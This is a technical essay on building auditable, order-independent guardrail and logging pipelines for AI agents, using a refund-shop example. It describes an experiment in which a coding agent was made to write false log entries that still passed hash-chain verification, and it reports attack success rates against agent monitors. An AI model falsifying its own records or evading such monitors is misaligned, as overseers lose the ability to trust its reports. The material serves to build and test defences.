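Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) points out that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim. Zhao proposes specifying the policy, the period, the records, their writers and the decision rule before anyone looks at the evidence.

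In Zhao's invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log shows a confirmation in its chat window, but the server that issues approvals has no record of an approval. If the server's log is complete, that one email disproves the firm's claim. To prove the claim, the firm would have to match every external email to an approval.

### Happened-before and vector clocks

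A log lists entries one after another even if the events took place at the same time on different machines. In 1978, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined a relation called happened-before, which keeps only the order that could matter for cause and effect. Event a happened before event b if one of these holds:

- Both took place in the same process, and a came first.
- a is the sending of a message, and b is its receipt.
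- A chain of such steps leads from a to b.

If neither event happened before the other, they are concurrent, and neither can have caused the other through the recorded messages. An event that happened before another may have influenced it, but didn't necessarily cause it.

Suppose the agent requests a $180 refund and, in the same reply, an email telling the customer that the refund is on its way. The agent software hands the calls to two workers. One denies the refund and the other sends the email. If the log lists the denial first, an investigator could conclude that the agent knew about the denial and lied to the customer.

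Vector clocks can rule this out. Each process keeps a list of counters, one for every process. Under the rules in *The Computer System Trail* (2026), a process adds 1 to its own counter at each event, including receiving a message, and attaches the whole list to any message it sends. For every other process, the receiver keeps the larger of its own count and the count in the message.

| Event | Agent software | Refund worker | Email worker |
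|---|---|---|---|
| Agent software sends the refund call | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent software sends the email call | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Refund worker receives its call | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Refund worker denies the refund and reports back | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Email worker receives its call | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Email worker sends the email | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Agent software receives the denial | 3 | 2 | 0 |

One event happened before another if none of its counters is larger and at least one is smaller. The denial's clock is (1, 2, 0) and the email's is (2, 0, 2). The denial's first counter is smaller but its second is larger, so the two events are concurrent. If the agent had requested the email after receiving the denial, the email's clock would be (3, 2, 2), and the denial would have happened before it.

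A Lamport clock, which has a single counter per process, can't make this distinction. It would number the denial 3 and the email 4, which is also consistent with the denial leading to the email. *Distributed Computing From First Principles* (2025) identifies the ability to detect concurrent events as the advantage of vector clocks. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) attaches vector clocks to messages between agents so that a monitor can apply rules to what each agent could have known at the time.

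Vector clocks track only the messages that carry them. If the refund worker writes "refused" in the customer's record and the email worker reads it, information passes between them, but their clocks still show the write and the read as concurrent. To show their order, the stored record would need to carry a clock too.

### When timestamps mislead

Ordinary timestamps can put an effect before its cause, because clocks on different machines show different times. Suppose the fraud classifier runs on a machine whose clock is 0.3 seconds fast. It allows a refund at 10:00:00.1 but logs the time as 10:00:00.4. The payment service, whose clock is right, pays the refund at 10:00:00.2. Sorted by time, the log shows the payment before the approval, and an investigator would conclude that the shop didn't wait for its classifier.

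*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) represents a timestamp t as the range from t − ε to t + ε, where ε is the clock's possible error. If ε is 0.3 seconds here, the approval took place between 10:00:00.1 and 10:00:00.7, and the payment between 9:59:59.9 and 10:00:00.5. The ranges overlap, so the timestamps can't show which came first, but a payment entry that names the approval it relied on can.

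The order of two log entries is more reliable when their timestamps are further apart. In Zhao's example, the server logs the approval of another email at 10:02:11, and the agent logs the email itself at 10:02:14. That order is reliable as long as each clock is off by less than 1.5 seconds.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an earlier test in which a monitor checked existing agent logs against rules about past events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the monitor could do little more than flag risky types of action.

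### What a hash chain proves

A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and almost any change to the data produces a different hash. In a hash-chained log, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so editing, removing or swapping old entries breaks the chain.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested this in *Agent Flight Recorder* on a log of 10,000 artificial events. The chain alone exposed every swap. It also exposed edits and deletions at nine of ten positions, missing them only at the last entry because no later entry contains its hash. Adding a combined fingerprint for every batch of 100 events exposed those changes too.

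Someone who controls the whole log can still rewrite it and recalculate every hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026) therefore lets operators store the latest hash outside the system, where an auditor can compare it with the log.

Even an unaltered chain proves only the order in which the software wrote the entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a single writer, which records the results of concurrent calls in a single sequence. If the refund denial reaches the writer a millisecond before the email, the chain permanently lists the denial first, but a chain written in the opposite order would also verify. Their recorder can tag concurrent calls as a group, so an auditor knows not to treat the order within the group as cause and effect.

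A valid hash chain can also contain false entries. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the coding agent aider a hash-chained log and made it record events falsely as it ran. Aider left out a model's reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in 14 others, and the chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Dai and colleagues also found gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several at once, the software rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this and one other reason, its records were missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and nothing in those records showed that calls were missing.

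The remedy is a second record that the agent software doesn't write. Dai and colleagues logged what passed between the software, the model and the environment, then checked each record against the other. Using rules fixed in advance, they detected 64 of 66 planted alterations and had no false alarms on 84 clean records. The shop already has such a record for its refunds, the payment company's list of transactions.

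### What existing systems record

Besanson's purchasing system writes one evidence record per decision. The record contains the order's details, each gate's verdict and the data behind it, the combined verdict, the deciding gate, and the rewrites in the order they ran. If the evidence gate replaced a cost, the record also includes the old and new costs and the hashes of the data that the gate read before the replacement.

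With this record and the original data store, an auditor can identify the data each gate used and confirm that it hasn't changed. The record alone isn't enough to recover the data, because hashes can't be reversed. An earlier draft of the paper claimed the record was enough, and a reviewer refuted the claim.

A second correction changed how the software identified stored costs. It originally hashed only the product and the value, so 3,478 substitutions pointed to 62 identifiers. An auditor could see which cost the gate had used, but not which of several identical entries it came from. Besanson added a sequence number and a date, so each substitution now points to one entry.

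The final verdict also may not show that a gate rewrote the action. When Besanson's gates rechecked a corrected order, the verdict was often "admit", while a single check recorded "substitute" for the same order. Counting the recorded rewrites, rather than the final verdicts, shows how often the gate corrected a cost.

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) sets an ordering rule for the events in its agent system. Each call that runs must have a permission decision, then a start, then a completion or failure. A denied call must have a decision and a cancelled outcome. An auditor can use this rule to find calls that ran without a decision.

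The rule doesn't set an order between calls. Agentao decides on all the calls in a reply before running any, and it may then run independent calls in parallel. For two such calls, the log can list the starts and completions in six orders, all of which satisfy the rule. Agentao also stops at the first permission rule that matches, and its event format has no separate field for the rules it didn't reach. Jin and colleagues describe the design but don't measure how well it works.

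Developers who build a log from Claude Code's hooks have to work around several gaps. Its PermissionDenied event covers only denials in auto mode, so a log that relies on it misses denials by hooks, deny rules and people. After parallel calls, the logging hooks also run concurrently, so their entries can arrive in any order. Permission-request hooks don't receive the call's identifier, so if the agent makes two identical calls, the log may not show which approval belongs to which call.

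Claude Code can also list the files that changed in a Git repository while a shell command ran. Anthropic warns that the list may miss a change or include a file that another process changed at the same time. If two agents share a repository, the list for one agent's command may therefore include the other agent's edit. Anthropic recommends using the list to find files to review, not to enforce a policy.

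### What replay needs

Replaying the checks is much easier than replaying the whole agent. *Faramesh* (2026) calls a decision record complete if software can evaluate the permission again without rerunning the agent or contacting live systems. For the $100 rule, the record needs only the refund amount and the rule's version.

Replaying the agent also requires the model's outputs, because a hosted model can answer the same prompt differently even at its most predictable setting (*Causal Agent Replay*, 2026). *The Log is the Agent* (2026) therefore stores every model and tool response and reuses it during replay. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) also records scheduling decisions, though its replay doesn't have to reproduce each thread's exact timing.

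Missing inputs can spoil a replay in ways that are hard to notice. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a test environment for agents. With the original settings restored, 42 replays passed their checks on printed output, database changes and test results. When Liu and Lu also reset the random-number generator before each step, 68 passed. In one case, an identical call returned a matching response but changed the database differently, so a log of only calls and responses would not have shown the difference.

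### A minimal record

The shop can work out what to log by asking what an investigator would get wrong if each piece of information were missing.

| What to record | Mistake without it |
|---|---|
| The call as proposed | A $5,000 request that a hook cut to $100 looks routine |
| The call as run, with its result | A rule appears to have approved $108 when it read 90 euros |
| Every verdict, with the version of the call, rule and stored data it used | Two refunds that overspend the budget look like a faulty rule |
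| Links to the entries each step relied on | An email sent at the same time as a denial looks like a lie |
| Checks that didn't run, and the reason | An investigator assumes that a missing check approved the call |

Recording data versions matters most when calls overlap. Suppose two $60 refunds both go through when only $100 of the daily budget is left. If the log shows that both approvals used version 17 of the budget, the investigator can see that the rule worked and that both checks read the balance before either payment changed it. Without the version numbers, the two approvals and two payments would suggest that the budget rule doesn't work.

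In a small system, each log entry can link to the earlier entries it depends on, instead of carrying a vector clock. An investigator can then follow the links backwards to find everything that could have influenced a payment. This works only if the software records every dependency, including data that one step wrote and another read.

Existing designs already record most of this. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a log that contains the requested action, the verdict, the action that ran and a hash of the data behind the verdict. The recorder by Bindschaedler and colleagues includes the proposed and executed calls, each guardrail's verdict, the policy version and any human approval. Neither has a separate field for skipped checks, but adding one is easy because the software can record where it stopped.

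If the rule ran first on the $180 refund, the shop's record would contain the proposed call, the rule's version and its denial, a note that no payment ran, and an entry such as "fraud classifier: skipped after denial". The investigator would know that the classifier had not run on the request and could run it on the saved call and customer history. The shop should also record the classifier's version, since a newer model might catch fraud that the old one would have missed.

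## Testing and building a pipeline whose order does not matter

A team doesn't have to test every order of its hooks and checks, because most reorderings can't change the result. It can find the ones that might in three steps:

1. List everything each step reads and writes, including files, stored data and outside services.
2. Draw a dot for each step and a line between any two steps that may not commute. Pairs that meet Bernstein's conditions need no line, and neither do two pure checks under a deny-wins rule.
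3. For every line, choose which of its two steps runs first. Test one order for each possible combination of choices.

### How many orders to test

Suppose the shop has four steps: the currency converter, the order-number formatter, the $100 rule, and a check that the agent's session hasn't expired. The graph has one line, because the converter writes the amount that the rule reads. The converter runs before the rule in 12 of the 24 possible orders and after it in the other 12, so two tests, one from each group, cover them all.

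One test per combination is enough because two orders that agree on every line give the same result. Swapping neighbouring steps that commute turns one order into the other, so both belong to the same trace, or class of equivalent orders.

Some combinations are impossible. If lines join A, B and C in a triangle, and A runs before B and B before C, then C can't run before A. The number of classes is therefore the number of ways to give every line a direction without creating a loop (the graph's acyclic orientations). If the graph has k lines and they form no closed ring, there are 2ᵏ classes.

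| Lines among four steps | Classes to test, out of 24 orders |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One | 2 |
| Three in a chain | 8 |
| Three in a triangle | 6 |
| Four in a ring | 14 |
| All six | 24 |

If the shop adds its fraud classifier, which reads the whole call, the graph gains a line from the classifier to the converter and another to the formatter. The 120 possible orders of the five steps then fall into only 8 classes, because the graph has three lines and they form no ring. If the software always runs the converter and the formatter first, every line has a fixed direction and only one class is left.

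Each class still needs suitable inputs. A refund of $80 passes whether the converter or the rule runs first, but a refund of 90 euros reveals the fault. Testers should choose values on both sides of each limit, before and after every rewrite.

A missing line in the graph is harder to notice. Running a few random orders from the same class can help catch one. If deterministic steps give different results, the list of reads and writes is incomplete. The team also has to recheck the graph whenever it adds a step. *Reduction for Structured Concurrent Programs* (2026) likewise says that whether a program statement can move past its neighbours depends on which other actions the program contains.

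Researchers have applied a similar method to server configuration. Puppet, a tool that sets up software and files on many machines, may apply a configuration's items in any order unless the configuration declares a dependency between them. *Rehearsal* (Shambaugh, Weiss and Guha, 2015) presents a program that determines whether all the permitted orders leave a machine in the same state. The program ignores files that only one item touches, uses a commutativity test to skip equivalent orders, and passes the rest to a solver as a logical formula.

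The usual comparison of reads and writes was too strict for Puppet. Many packages create shared directories such as /usr/bin if they are missing, so almost any two packages appeared to conflict. Shambaugh and colleagues added a separate category for "make sure this directory exists" operations, which can run in any order among themselves. A guardrail team could do the same for hooks that only add a label to a set. But Rehearsal can fully determine whether order matters only because it models each item as a small program without loops, acting on a known set of files, which nobody can do for a language-model classifier.

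### Testing calls that run at the same time

Concurrent tool calls have even more possible orders. A model checker is a program that searches a system's possible executions for one that breaks a rule. *Quantifying the Advantage of Coarser DPOR* (2026) explains that modern model checkers for concurrent programs use partial-order reduction, which groups equivalent executions and explores representatives of each group. Some, such as Nidhugg and GenMC, can visit exactly one execution per group.

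The two $60 refunds that draw on the last $100 of the daily budget each involve a check followed by a payment, and these four steps can interleave in six ways. The checks only read the balance, so their order relative to each other doesn't matter, which leaves four classes of equivalent orderings. If the tester also declares that the order of the two subtractions doesn't matter, three classes remain: customer 1's refund finishes before customer 2's begins, customer 2's finishes before customer 1's begins, or both checks come before both payments. Only the third class overspends, and testing one ordering from it is enough to expose the fault.

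The saving grows quickly. Ten refunds on ten separate budgets have about 2.4 quadrillion interleavings, all in one class.

A tester can merge classes further by using a looser definition of "equivalent". Reads-from equivalence treats two executions as the same if every read gets its value from the same write. If two calls each write a "last checked" time that nothing reads, the order of those writes no longer matters. The final value may still depend on that order, so a tester who cares about it should add a read at the end.

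Some swaps are safe in only one direction, a property that *On the Complexity of Checking Soundness of Natural Reductions* (2026) calls semi-commutativity. Suppose one call releases reserved money and another waits until it can reserve some. A reservation that could succeed before the release could also succeed after it, but one that succeeds after the release might not have succeeded before it. A tester can therefore move the release earlier without losing any behaviour.

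The test also has to make the chosen order happen. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, has a standard component that starts all the tool calls in a model's reply at once. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) found that these calls took effect in the order they finished. When every tool took equally long, they always took effect in the order the model had requested them. A test with identical dummy tools would therefore pass every time, so testers should give the tools different delays, then repeat the test with the delays reversed. Models also differ in whether they put order-dependent calls into one reply, and a new version of a model can change this.

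A proof can sometimes replace these tests. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a system that puts simultaneous proposals in an arbitrary order and whose safety theorems hold for every order. This approach suits a budget limit, where either customer may get the money as long as the shop doesn't pay both.

### Testing a classifier whose answers vary

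A classifier might deny a refund when the guardrails run in one order and allow it when they run in another, even if the order has no effect, because its answers may vary between runs of the same order. Testers can check for this by running each order many times and comparing the variation between orders with the variation within each order.

Suppose the shop submits the same forbidden refund repeatedly, with the evidence in one of two orders. The classifier denies it 80% of the time in order A and 60% of the time in order B. Two runs in order A disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and two runs in order B disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. The average is 0.40. A run in order A and a run in order B disagree with probability 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44.

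Order B lets through 40% of forbidden refunds and order A only 20%, but the disagreement between the orders (0.44) is just 0.04 higher than the average disagreement within them (0.40). That gap equals (p − q)², where p and q are the two denial rates. Squaring makes a moderate difference look tiny, so it is better to compare the denial rates directly.

The number of runs matters too. With ten runs per order, these rates mean 8 denials against 6. To check whether chance could explain the gap, the shop can shuffle the labels "A" and "B" among the 20 answers many times and count how often the gap is at least as large. This happens in about 63% of shuffles, so the test does not show that order matters. With 100 runs per order, the same rates mean 80 denials against 60, and fewer than one shuffle in 200 gives a gap that large.

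The runs should alternate between the two orderings, so that a change to the model halfway through affects both equally. The shop should also test many different refunds, including legitimate ones, because a single refund can't represent all its traffic. If it tests dozens of orderings, a few will give different results by chance, so it should repeat any surprising result on new runs.

The same arithmetic applies to published results. *NRT-Bench* measured how often attackers drove a simulated plant into an unsafe state, with 72 sessions for each model and setting. In one setting with all ten guardrails on, adding an AI safety advisor cut successful attacks on GPT-5.4 mini from 15 to 1, while successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 24 to 31. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but a difference as large as the rise would appear by chance more than one time in five. The experiment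 turned defences on and off but did not reorder them. It still shows why a team should repeat its tests after changing models.

### What static checks can verify

Static checks examine a pipeline before any call runs. They take little enough effort to repeat after every change, but each one detects only certain mistakes.

The CONTINUITY system by Zheng and Yang includes a linter, a program that checks a configuration for mistakes before any call runs. It confirms that everything a stage requires comes from the start of the chain or an earlier stage, so a configuration that put the adapter before the policy check would fail. The linter can't detect undeclared dependencies. It also can't check whether signatures are valid or whether values and transformations are correct, so the system checks those at run time.

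NRT-Bench runs its guardrails in a fixed order, starting with the check on a message's origin. The simulator will not start if a guardrail is enabled without another that it needs. This catches missing steps, but not a badly chosen order. Such a specification is also easy to get wrong. The paper labels the check that requires two people for important actions G2 in its list of guardrails, but G3 in its list of dependencies. Referring to steps by name avoids this mismatch.

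Other systems check the rules themselves. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to turn written company policies into rules that ordinary software can enforce. One policy required authenticating the user at the start of a conversation. The model produced a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could start. NOMOS detects this by checking whether a rule blocks the tools that can satisfy it, then exempts those tools.

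NOMOS repaired or rejected 29 of 79 proposed rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a retailer because of such structural faults. After it merged duplicates and dropped rules that the model didn't propose consistently, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. With those rules in force, the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer.

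NOMOS checks for deadlock one rule at a time, so it misses cases where two rules each block the tool the other needs. It also can't detect when a well-formed rule misstates the policy. In a telecom test, the policy required checking that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the resulting rule forbade payment requests for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rules over recorded conversations, where the faulty rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. A team that keeps logs can run the same test before enabling a new rule.

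The policies of FORGE, the monitor by Palumbo and colleagues, can be searched offline for redundant rules and for contradictions between allow and deny rules, although the search may miss some of these when rules refer to themselves. At run time, FORGE waits until it has recorded every event that the proposed call depends on, so a delay in the event log can't make it miss an earlier file access.

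FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the recorded facts are accurate. On the AgentDojo test suite, adding FORGE to a defence that repeats the user's request in the prompt cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 83.7% to 62.5%.

### A reference design

The fewer lines a pipeline's graph has, the less there is to test. The following design keeps the lines between rewriting hooks, where the order is easy to fix, and removes them between checks:

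1. Normalise the call. The software puts every field into one standard form and rejects fields it doesn't recognise, so every later step and the payment tool interpret the call in the same way.
2. Rewrite it in a declared order. For the shop, this means converting the currency and then deducting the fee, in one script under version control.
3. Freeze it. The software stores a hash of the finished call, and any later change cancels the verdicts. Zheng and Yang's permits work like this: each contains the hash of one exact action, and the service that carries out the action compares the two.
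4. Run all the pure checks on the frozen call, using the same copy of the stored data. They can run in any order or all at once. A check that fails or times out counts as a denial.
5. Combine the verdicts with a deny-wins rule. If the result is "ask", the approver sees the frozen call, and any edit sends it back to the first step.
6. Check the shared limits and commit in one atomic step. No earlier check can guarantee that the budget will still be there when the payment goes out.

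Kubernetes uses much of this design for requests to create or change objects. It runs its checks after all rewrites and, by default, rejects a request if a service fails or answers late, according to *Dynamic Admission Control*. The Kubernetes design document *admission control webhooks* puts the resource quota last so that a request rejected by an earlier step doesn't use any quota. The shop's budget and monthly refund count belong at the end for the same reason.

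In one example, the agent requests a refund of 70 euros when one euro is worth $1.20. It writes the order number as "a-1042" and the currency as "eur", and the software normalises them to "A-1042" and "EUR". The rewriting script converts 70 euros to $84 and deducts the $10 fee, leaving $74. The software then freezes the call.

The $100 rule returns "allow". The fraud classifier receives both the original request and the frozen call. It finds that this is the customer's third return this month and returns "ask", so the combined verdict is also "ask". Before contacting the approver, the software checks that the daily budget has at least $74 left and that the customer is below the monthly limit, and reserves both in one transaction so that the money stays available during a long wait.

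The approver sees a refund of $74 on order A-1042 and approves it. The software reruns the checks on current data, and now only a denial would stop the refund. The payment tool confirms that the hash matches and that the approval is still in force, then sends the payment with a fixed key so that a retry can't pay twice. The software then confirms the reservation. If the approver had refused, the software would have released the $74.

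A refund of 90 euros would become $98 after the fee and pass the $100 rule. If the shop wants the limit to apply to the customer's claim rather than the payment, the script should store the amount before the fee in a separate field, and the rule should read that field.

In Claude Code, one hook script can perform the first five steps and leave any "ask" to the normal permission prompt. The last step belongs inside the refund tool, because a hook returns its verdict before the tool starts. Other hooks, such as those from plugins, could still change the call, so the tool should reject any call that doesn't match the stored hash. The tool would reserve the money only after the approval, so the budget may occasionally be empty when an approved refund reaches the tool.

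### Fixing the order or making the steps commute

To keep order from causing surprises, a team can choose one order and treat it as part of the policy, as Besanson recommends when hooks that perform rewrites don't commute. Alternatively, it can design the steps so that their order has no effect.

A fixed order is easier to add to an existing pipeline, because nobody has to rewrite the hooks. It also allows short exceptions, such as a narrow allow rule above a broad deny rule. Auditing a fixed order requires a record of what ran as well as the configuration. Kubernetes can log the round and position in which each rewriting service ran, and whether it changed the object.

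Declaring an unnecessary order can cause problems when several teams contribute steps. In an example from Shambaugh and colleagues, two Puppet modules both install the tools make and m4, which don't depend on each other. To be safe, each module's author declared an installation order, but they chose opposite orders, so nobody can use the modules together. Declaring only the dependencies that matter avoids this conflict.

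Sometimes no order works, and the requirements have to change. Another of their examples removes the programming language Perl and installs Go, which needed Perl on the version of Ubuntu they used. One order leaves both languages on the machine, and the other leaves neither. A contributor on the Kubernetes issue tracker similarly concluded that no order would let the AlwaysPull plugin work with the Istio sidecar, an added helper container.

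Steps that commute can run in parallel, and a plugin can add a check that works at any position in the pipeline. But each step can do less. A check can't repair a call, and an exception has to go inside the deny rule it modifies. Making steps commute can also just move the ordering decision elsewhere. The fee hook and the clip hook, which lowers large refunds to $100, would commute if they only recorded "fee: 10" and "maximum: 100". The software would then calculate the payment from both records, and its formula would have to specify whether to subtract the fee before or after applying the maximum. This is still an improvement because the decision is now in one readable line.

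Most pipelines should combine the two approaches by running the few rewriters in a fixed order, followed by independent checks. Order-dependence is worth keeping when someone can explain it as a business rule. For example, an approval must come before a payment, an agent that has read a customer's file may no longer email outsiders, and the first valid claim on a limited budget may reasonably win. Running quick checks first is also worthwhile because it saves time without changing the verdict. If the only explanation for an order is that someone installed one hook before another, the team should remove the dependence or decide which order it wants.
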